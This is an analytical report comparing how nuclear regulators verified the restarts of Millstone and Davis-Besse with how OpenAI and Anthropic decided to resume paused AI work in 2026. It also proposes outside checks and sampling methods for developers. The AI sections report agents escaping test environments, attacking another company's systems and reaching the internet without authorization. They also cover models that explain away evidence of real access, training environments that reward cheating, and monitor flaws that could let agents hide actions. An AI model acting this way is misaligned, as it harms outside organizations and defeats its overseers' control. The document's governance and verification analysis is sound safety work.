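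Haber led the evaluation before restart and used the same method again afterward, so her two results are easier to compare than most. In her November 2004 report, which FENOC submitted in *Resubmittal of Redacted Organizational Safety Culture and Safety Conscious Work Environment Independent* (2005), she found that staff attitudes had stayed the same or slightly declined. Staff did not consistently accept responsibility for safety, and many did not believe that the plant had a strong safety-conscious work environment. She also judged FirstEnergy's own annual report on its culture less insightful than her team's results, and warned that an "engineering culture approach" would not solve non-engineering problems.

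An outside team's November 2004 assessment raises doubts about the decision to close restart item 4.b. In February 2004 the NRC panel had accepted that FirstEnergy's corrective actions on management and human performance were working, but the team, using a consistent method, found no significant change since February 2003, about a year before the restart. Both judgements could be right if the culture improved during 2003 and then declined, which would fit the falling survey results. In that case, the improvement had disappeared by November 2004, about seven months after the restart.

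Haber presented her findings to managers on 21 December 2004 and to the whole site on 5 January 2005. FirstEnergy chose a planned outage that month to start addressing them, and told its managers to focus on matters such as safety versus schedule and openness about new problems. During the outage, workers found leakage and air voids in a pump that removes heat from the shut-down reactor. Managers had the pump analysed and repaired, although this lengthened the outage.

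When an NRC team held 19 group interviews that autumn, staff repeatedly mentioned the outage. The NRC reported that this was the first time since 2002 that staff had credited specific management actions with improving the safety culture. They described one manager who stopped a more senior colleague's bad behavior by telling him, "We don't do that around here anymore." Many were still waiting to see whether managers would behave the same way in the next refuelling outage. Several people in one department said they had seen an act of retaliation, and staff in several departments doubted that the employee concerns program was independent and confidential.

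The NRC had ended the oversight panel's special supervision in mid-2005, before these interviews, but the yearly assessments continued. SYNERGY carried out the 2006 assessment, which led to another action plan (FENOC's *Submittal of the 2006 Organizational Safety Culture, including Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2007)). In 2007 the same firm found nothing that required an action plan. FENOC's *Submittal of the 2007 Organizational Safety Culture and Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2008) reports that staff answers on 180 of 182 questions counted as strengths by industry standards. Seven percent of staff knew of a colleague who had received a negative reaction from managers after raising a nuclear safety concern in the past year, compared with an industry average of 17.5%.

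SYNERGY thought the ratings were "somewhat inflated", because staff may have been comparing the plant with its own worst period instead of with the best plants elsewhere. It also used a different method from Haber's, so its 2007 result can't be compared directly with her 2004 one. The comparison between 2006 and 2007 is sounder. Of the 179 questions the firm could compare, ratings held steady or improved on 176.

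A less subjective test came in 2010, when FirstEnergy found cracked and leaking nozzles in the reactor's replacement lid during a refuelling outage. The same kind of fault had led to the hole in the old lid, but this time the company caught the leak before acid had seriously damaged the steel. It installed a new lid in 2011. To bring the lid in, workers cut an opening in the concrete building around the containment, and they found cracks in the concrete. Neither discovery means that the safety culture had failed, and the discovery of the leak is modest evidence that people now looked for leaks and acted on them.

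### Fit at restart and fit afterwards

NRC staff told the Commission that Millstone Unit 3 had been "operating acceptably" since its startup (NRC, 1999). None of the restarted reactors had a serious accident, but this is weak evidence that the improvements lasted, because serious accidents are rare even at badly run plants. Davis-Besse, for example, operated for years without one while acid ate through the lid of its reactor vessel.

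Smaller events are better evidence of a plant's condition when it restarted. On 15 January 1999, a trainee operator at Unit 3 was studying a control panel for the fire-suppression system and blew dust off a circuit card. This set off the system, which released carbon dioxide into a room full of cables. Air pressure then pushed some of the gas toward the control room, though the concentration stayed well below the danger limit. Some operators were not qualified to use the breathing apparatus they needed, because the licensee had assumed that the gas could not reach the control room. Nobody had questioned that assumption, even though the recovery was supposed to change the habit of leaving assumptions unquestioned.

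The same week, the licensee's vice-president for engineering, Dave Amerine, told the NRC that an internal board was still rejecting 25% to 50% of his department's work. Most rejections were for administrative errors, but he called the rate "absolutely not satisfactory".

The evidence therefore indicates that, on the day of restart, the equipment was good enough to run safely and the operators were probably good enough too. It doesn't show that either licensee had finished repairing its organization. At Davis-Besse, Haber's results suggest that any improvement in attitudes was not yet secure.

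The claim that the plants stayed fit has better support, since it rests on years of operation and several inspections by different people. But the NRC supervised the plants heavily for the first years. The official in charge of inspecting Millstone reported directly to the regional administrator, which was unusual, and in early 2000 NRC inspectors completed their third review of the work environment since the previous July. Good results under heavy supervision could not show how the organizations would behave without it. Millstone's 2020 results are more useful for that because the station was under normal oversight, although by then it had belonged to another company for almost two decades.

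### Did outside verification cause the improvement?

New management is the obvious rival explanation at Millstone. Bruce Kenyon arrived as the licensee's president in September 1996 and brought in managers from other utilities to run each unit's recovery. One of them, Marty Bowling of Virginia Power, told Nuclear Engineering International that the root cause of Millstone's problems was "ineffective leadership".

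The timing favors this explanation for the work environment. Staff ratings of their managers rose between November 1996 and November 1997. About nine-tenths of that rise had happened by June 1997, when Little Harbor was only starting its interviews, so the firm can't have caused most of it. The NRC's order may have contributed, because managers knew from October 1996 that outsiders were coming and that the restart depended on them. The effect of Kenyon's arrival can't be separated from the effect of the order in these ratings, because the two came within weeks of each other.

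The case for crediting outside verification is much stronger for some of the engineering improvements. Sargent & Lundy confirmed about 600 discrepancies at Unit 3 that the licensee's own review had missed, and the licensee had to correct them. Bowling told the Commission in 1999 that the company had also widened its reviews in about ten areas after findings at Unit 3 by Sargent & Lundy, the NRC or its own staff, and had applied all of these wider reviews to Unit 2. So the outside check also affected work that the outside engineers never examined. It is harder to say whether the check made the licensee's engineers more careful in the long run, because the internal board was still sending back much of their work.

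Davis-Besse offers the clearest sign that an outside judgement of culture changed behavior. After Haber reported, managers made the problems she had criticized priorities for the January outage, and months later staff described that outage as the turning point. Managers were also under pressure from the NRC, which had criticized the company's communication in October, and from FirstEnergy's own survey that month, which had shown a decline. Some staff thought lower turnover among managers had helped too. But the company's action plan cites Haber's findings by number, so they at least shaped its response.

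Money mattered at both sites. Millstone's licensee had greatly enlarged its concerns program, and FirstEnergy put extra funds into clearing Davis-Besse's backlog of work. Without the spending, nobody would have had time to fix the problems listed in the outside reports. In 2007, some Davis-Besse staff still worried that the company would cut resources again.

A change of owner does not explain the first improvements well. Little Harbor and the NRC found improvements at Millstone before Dominion bought the station, and FirstEnergy owned Davis-Besse throughout its recovery. Dominion may well have helped sustain Millstone's performance afterwards.

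Some recovery was also likely without any of these causes. Regulators single out plants when they are at their worst, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one. This could explain part of a rise in survey scores or a fall in complaints, but not the correction of 600 discrepancies.

### Two other restarts

Two other plants provide a rough check on whether Millstone and Davis-Besse were exceptional. American Electric Power shut both D.C. Cook reactors in Michigan in September 1997, after an NRC design inspection raised doubts about their emergency cooling. Both restarted in 2000 and ran for many years afterwards. Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, shut for refuelling in April 2011 and stayed shut after a flood, an electrical fire and the discovery of wider problems. It restarted in December 2013, but its owner closed it for good in October 2016 because it cost too much to run. That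 left less than three years to see whether its improvements would last.

None of the four sites returned to Manual Chapter 0350 oversight after restarting. If their outcomes were independent, zero relapses at four sites would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a relapse rate of up to 53%. The sample is also biased toward success, because each site had an owner willing to pay for a long recovery and persuaded the NRC that the recovery had succeeded. Millstone Unit 1 could not relapse because its owner gave up and it never restarted.

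Researchers would need similar plants that recovered without outside verification to measure what it adds, and the NRC had good reasons not to create such a group. Even comparing Millstone, which had a large outside engineering check, with Davis-Besse, where NRC inspectors did most of that work, can't isolate the verifier's effect, because the plants had different faults and owners and recovered in different decades.

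## Who decided that paused AI work could resume in 2026?

The American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their work in the summer of 2026, each after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running code and using software tools) had entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI paused again in September. Each company decided for itself when to resume. Outside researchers investigated some of what had gone wrong, but neither company had to convince a body like the NRC's Davis-Besse panel that it was ready.

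The pauses were also much narrower than a reactor shutdown. They mostly affected evaluations of what models can do and how they behave, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They did not cover models the companies were already selling, so the main harm to the companies was delay. That could still be expensive, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

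### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided which workloads could resume, one by one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

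OpenAI's account of why it paused was not entirely consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. Its internal Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached this "Critical" level. But in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure. The reason for a pause affects what a company should have to prove. It needs stronger safeguards if its model is more dangerous, but if a safeguard has failed, it also needs to explain why nobody noticed the weakness earlier.

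OpenAI's explanation in these two posts was mostly technical. The company said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It also had shared services that might be vulnerable and accounts with more permanent access than they needed. OpenAI did not say who had accepted these gaps or whether anyone had objected. The NRC asked such questions at Millstone, and the answers led it to the plant operator's leadership.

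OpenAI's new requirements were more specific. They included stronger barriers between its research workloads and the internet, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An outsider could test a rule like this by staging a breach and timing the response. But OpenAI also wanted "more evidence of alignment" (that is, of models behaving as intended) before it went ahead with the large run, and did not say how much would be enough.

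OpenAI decided that the new requirements were in place and restarted the large run on 28 August, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It published some test results four days later. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. The strength of this result depends on the number of tests. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with Astra trying about 3% of the time. That would be about 36 agents in a group of 1,200, roughly the number involved in the July incident. The restarted run was also meant to produce future versions of Astra, which might behave differently after more training.

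The US government learned of the delay to Astra because OpenAI chose to report it. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had already handled a smaller problem in the same way. It paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after finding failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. It then wrote new evaluations, improved its monitoring and restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A company can learn a lot from such a cycle, but it has to trust new evaluations written by the same organization that missed the problem the first time.

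### Anthropic's narrower pauses

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A test environment run by another organization had wrongly been left connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident involving an Anthropic model during the institute's own testing.

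Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It had paused outside organizations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its own. It had also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. According to Axios, however, the company had said in mid-August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had paused training in certain environments, not all training of a model. An announcement that a company has or hasn't paused is therefore of little use unless it lists which work has stopped.

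Anthropic said more than OpenAI about how its own organization had failed. It called the incidents a failure of operational security, because it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that they were connected to the real internet, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

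That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic later acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. The earliest unauthorized access had happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, as members of Congress pointed out in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office. Teams were therefore passing Anthropic's internal tests while the failure remained undiscovered, because the criteria did not cover the area where it occurred.

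Anthropic's second effort was to fix faulty training environments. Some rewarded models for cheating or set them impossible tasks, and the company was creating new ones faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty, and required staff to recertify each repaired environment before using it in training again. This was the closest either company came to a restart checklist, although Anthropic both wrote the conditions and decided whether it had met them. Later, reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in use. Millstone's managers had likewise been slow to act on warnings from their own auditors.

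Anthropic resumed its own cybersecurity evaluations after installing software to block attempted escapes and moving high-risk tests to better isolated systems. It resumed outside evaluations after asking testers to commit to practices such as confirming before each evaluation that the environment was sealed. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning. It kept some environments closed until someone reviewed them by hand, and others until it improved its monitoring software.

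Nobody outside the company had to approve these decisions. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review of the incidents with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but it resumed without waiting for the review. The members of Congress also noted that Anthropic had started checking its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such serious misbehavior. It has since added tests for it, but the fact that its earlier audits missed the problem is a reason for someone else to check the new tests too.

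### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The NRC's restart procedure, in contrast, calls for a public meeting before the agency decides.

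OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this work offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming the work.

Like the flow tests at Millstone, this was a serious test, because it found faults that a document review might well have missed. But OpenAI ran the attack, judged the results and decided when it had tested enough. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company also claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a difficult route, or one that the monitors would detect only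 after an agent had used it.

The September incident also casts some doubt on OpenAI's judgement in August, because it happened less than four weeks after the company restarted its large training run under stricter rules. One configuration error doesn't prove that those rules were inadequate, and OpenAI said it had contained the incident. But when Davis-Besse's operators repeated their earlier mistakes, the NRC delayed the restart and inspected again. OpenAI had no outside body to do this. Eleven days, which may be enough to repair software, is too short a time to show that an organization has stopped making the kind of mistake that led to the pause.

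### What the outside researchers examined

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted its large run.

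The report did not address whether work should restart, though its timing might suggest that it supported the restart. The researchers studied what the agents had done and why. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and earlier incidents in training. They did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. A regulator could use their work to judge whether OpenAI understood the agents' behavior, but would need further evidence that the repairs had worked.

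Within their scope, the researchers had good access but depended on OpenAI for the data. The first visit was supposed to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back with fuller data after they questioned how it had assembled its datasets, and again after they noted that the records were incomplete. FirstEnergy had similarly chosen which employees its outside consultants interviewed at Davis-Besse. The amount of material also weakened the analysis, because the researchers had to leave much of the work to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

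METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, and it estimated that this use was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description in the text, and they stated that it had not.

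The researchers also knew that a damaging report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and wrote that this had affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Paying METR from a central fund, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat, would not remove this pressure, because METR depends on companies more for access than for money. A legal right of access would address it more directly.

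OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the advisers validated key findings and helped identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. Their work therefore dealt more directly with the repairs than METR's did. But OpenAI described them as advisers, and a firm that helps choose a remedy is poorly placed to judge whether it was the right one.

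The outside work most relevant to resuming work was a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood, from 21 July to 11 August. Each organization sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could access internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and they could not take their OpenAI devices off the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

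This evidence was important because OpenAI was relying on better monitoring as a reason to resume. But the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI later told them that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it used in production, but they had not verified the repairs. At Millstone, Sargent & Lundy kept such findings open until the licensee had done the necessary work.

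The pilot's terms also restricted what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the removals. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a flaw could help an attacker. A public summary could still have included the number of vulnerabilities, their severity and whether an outsider had checked each repair.

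METR has since called for AI developers to keep systematic records of incidents, and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the right to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. Either proposal would produce better explanations of incidents, but someone would still have to decide whether the company was fit to resume. The Safety Board similarly makes recommendations and leaves it to regulators to ground aircraft.

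### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Late that month both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary. It left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to, according to *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva.

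Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that requirement, which Sargent & Lundy had to meet during its work at Millstone.

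Anthropic's later agreement with METR went well beyond the terms of the OpenAI pilot. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Not every evaluator gets these terms. SecureBio, for example, which specializes in biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

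Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The access is similar, but a bank inspector's agency can order the bank to change what it does, while METR's main power is to publish criticism.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise because they did not provide employee-level access. OpenAI also signed them more than six weeks after it had resumed training, too late to inform that decision.

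AI companies have reason to be careful, since an evaluator could take valuable technical knowledge to a competitor. This risk could justify confidentiality rules or a temporary ban on working for rivals, but it is a weaker reason to stop evaluators from saying they lacked the information to reach a conclusion.

### Could a government have stopped the work?

The NRC could require an outside check before a restart because a reactor needs a federal licence to operate. American AI developers need no such licence to train a model, so no official can refuse to let them resume in the same way. The table compares the NRC's powers at Millstone with the main laws, bills and promises that apply to AI developers.

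| Measure | Can it stop work? | Does it require an outside check? | Can it make resumption depend on one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC orders at Millstone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | It can take a model off the EU market, but probably can't stop training before release | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Possibly, for a return to the EU market |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, audits from 2028 | No |
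| California SB 813, as introduced | No | No, certification would be voluntary | No |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | No | No, it would regulate auditors | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | Only as a voluntary pledge | No |
| Pledges to embed evaluators | No | Only as a company's own promise | No |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers over AI models. It could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to investigate a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce such a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

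Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's promises binding, much as the NRC's confirmatory order did at Millstone. A developer might promise to keep a model off the European market until an outside verifier had confirmed its repairs. But the Act has no restart procedure like Manual Chapter 0350, so the developer would have to offer such a promise.

These powers are poorly suited to what happened in 2026. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The Commission might have had more authority over GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR found had also taken part in the evaluation, but withdrawing Sol from sale would not have stopped OpenAI from training Sol's successors.

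The American state measures rely mainly on disclosure and audits. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to requiring an ICAVP-style check, but its audits start in 2028 and take place whether or not a developer has paused. An audit on a fixed timetable could find weaknesses before an incident, whereas the NRC's orders at Millstone came too late to do so. It would be less useful to a company that halted work a month after the audit.

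In California, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits, so losing it could have hurt them, but they could have continued training without it. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures could make outside checks more trustworthy, but they would not have required anyone to commission one.

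New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state would therefore learn of an incident like those of 2026 much sooner, but it would need other powers, or persuasion, to keep the work paused until someone had checked the repairs.

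## Which technical repairs could outsiders verify at an AI developer?

Sargent & Lundy's engineers could call a valve faulty because a document specified how it should work. An outside verifier at a halted AI developer would also need a written requirement and something observable to compare with it. Many of the repairs AI developers made in 2026 meet this test. For example, a verifier can check whether a network connection is open, whether an account has a certain permission, and whether a monitor raises an alarm in time. It is much harder to verify whether retraining has repaired a model's behavior, because no document specifies what the inside of a sound model looks like.

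According to Callan, the ICAVP had to establish that the Millstone licensee had found and fixed its defects, had documented the requirements it was working to, and could control later changes. An AI developer could face the same three tests, though it would have trouble documenting its requirements.

### What would replace the design basis?

For each system they examined, Sargent & Lundy's engineers first made a checklist of every requirement in the design and licensing documents. A colleague verified the checklist before anyone used it to judge the equipment. Under the firm's procedure (Raheja, Bass and Neri, 1997, *Audit Plan for Independent Corrective Action Verification Program*), a contradiction between two documents itself counted as a discrepancy.

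A verifier at an AI developer would have to build the checklist from several kinds of document. The broadest are developers' published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that these policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate, but such conditions are too general for checking a test environment's configuration. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California and EU law in mind, covers models the company has released but only some risks from models it uses internally. A verifier who relied on it alone might have found no requirement that applied to the internal prototype behind the July attack.

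A safety case is closer to a design basis. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

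On 28 September 2026, eight days after its second pause began, OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required safety reviews both before a model moved from research to internal use and before release.

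A safety case helps a verifier because it identifies the safeguards its argument depends on. But the developer writes it and may leave out a risk it hasn't thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's guidelines but pointed out one such gap. He wanted any attempt by a model to misbehave to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it.

Specific operating rules would be the easiest documents to check. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has a central control that can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Because the control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, a verifier could test it once instead of testing a separate switch for each project.

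OpenAI's September guidelines add several recommendations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes rules on vetoes, unanswered alerts and tracing the later uses of a misaligned model. An outsider could test each of these:

| Rule or claim | Possible outside test |
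|---|---|
| Training environments have no live internet access | Try to reach an outside server from each environment |
| A central control stops research workloads within 35 seconds | Order a stop without warning and time it |
| A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Trigger an alert and have the person on call ignore it |
| Nobody can alter the records of agents' actions | Try to edit a record from an administrator's account |
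| Several senior leaders can each veto a training run | Compare the dates of their decisions with the start of the run |
| Staff can trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data | Pick a model and compare the staff's list with computer logs |

The last test resembles Sargent & Lundy's question about whether the licensee repairing Millstone had looked for the same fault elsewhere. A misaligned model may have produced data for other models or graded their work, so repairing only that model could leave the others affected.

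### Which systems would be on the list?

At Millstone, the plant's systems were already grouped under a federal maintenance rule, so the licensee and the NRC could agree on a list of 88 systems. AI developers have no such list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. A developer may have many versions of a model, some in research and some customized for clients, as well as internal tools with more permissions than the public product.

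A halted developer would therefore have to start with a register of its models, test environments, monitoring systems and privileged accounts. The register should include environments run by contractors, since Anthropic's models reached the internet through one of these. Outsiders could check the register against records of computing use, because an unlisted training run would occupy many chips. Brundage and colleagues point out that unexplained computing use may mean the company doesn't understand its own activities or is trying to mislead auditors.

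The outsiders could then adapt the three tiers of the Millstone check. For a vertical slice, they would choose one test environment, compare its configuration with its written rules, try to escape it, and see whether the monitor detected the attempt and someone responded. Across a larger group of systems, they would test only the features the safety case most depends on, such as how long it takes to stop a run. They would also examine how staff make changes, including who can open a network connection, give a model a new tool or raise an alert threshold.

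Deciding where one system ends would be harder. A stopping point like Sargent & Lundy's first isolation valve would be risky, because an AI agent might escape through the connection where the reviewers stopped. Brundage and colleagues also warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. A partial answer, from OpenAI's guidelines, is to attack every service a model could access during training, including stores of saved web pages.

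### How would outsiders grade what they found?

The NRC's four levels could apply to AI developers if layers of protection took the place of a reactor's duplicate trains. A Level 1 finding would be a way for an agent to reach outside systems without anything stopping or reporting it. At Level 2, one layer would have failed, but another would have stopped the agent in time. A Level 3 finding would be a violation of a written rule that didn't disable any layer, such as an account with a permission it didn't need. Level 4 would cover errors in documents.

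A barrier and a monitor may depend on the same software, and a capable agent may get past both, since monitors can have flaws like those METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. A verifier should therefore grade a failed barrier as Level 1 rather than Level 2 unless a test shows that the remaining layer works.

The regulator should also write the rule for widening the search before the outsiders start, rather than partway through, as happened at Unit 3. Test environments are more alike than reactor systems, so an automatic rule would be more practical than it was at Millstone. For example, any Level 1 or 2 finding could require the developer to review every environment again, and the outsiders would then draw a new sample.

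### An invented case: 400 test environments

In an invented example, an AI developer halts work because it misconfigured some of its 400 test environments. It reviews all of them and declares them repaired. Outside engineers then choose 40 at random and examine them closely.

If 20 environments are still faulty, the same calculation as for Millstone's 15 systems gives the chance that all 20 are among the 360 the outsiders did not draw:

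(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (341/381) ≈ 0.12

The outsiders therefore have about an 88% chance of drawing at least one faulty environment. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that no more than 27 of the 400, or about 7%, are faulty. A larger sample helps, but much less if there are only a few faults:

| Environments drawn | Chance of missing all 20 faulty ones | Chance of missing all if only five are faulty |
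|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12% | 59% |
| 55 | 5% | 48% |
| 80 | 1% | 33% |
| 180 | Under 0.01% | 5% |

These figures assume that the engineers recognize every fault in the environments they examine. If they recognize only four in five, the chance of finding nothing in a sample of 40 rises from 12% to 18%. The rule for widening the search matters even more. If the regulator required two faulty environments before widening it, the outsiders would find too few 39% of the time.

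They could also choose environments by risk. Suppose that 100 of the 400 let models use network tools, and the outsiders draw 30 of their 40 from this group. If 15 of the 20 faults are in this group, the chance of missing every fault is about 0.2%. But if only two are, the chance is 26%, which is worse than with a purely random draw. Faults do not always turn up where reviewers expect the most risk, as Millstone's ventilation systems showed, so it would be sensible to use both methods, with enough random draws to detect whether reviewers are wrong about where the risks are.

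Choosing environments by how they were made may work better than choosing them by risk. Suppose that staff copied them from 20 templates, using each one 20 times, and that all 20 faults came from a single bad template. A random draw would still miss the faults 12% of the time, but drawing two environments from each template would always find the problem, provided that the copies were checked to have stayed alike. Sargent & Lundy could examine a sample of repetitive calculations, rather than all of them, if the NRC approved its technical reasons.

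Software is also easier to test automatically than a reactor. An automated test could try to reach the internet from all 400 environments, perhaps in a day, so the outsiders would not need to rely on a sample for that check. They could spend their time on faults that require judgement, such as an environment that rewards a model for cheating. They should also check the automated test by running it on environments with known routes to the internet.

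### How much would outsiders have to take on trust?

Engineers who rely on a developer's own records may examine 40 environments carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues address this problem by proposing four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, led the proposal.

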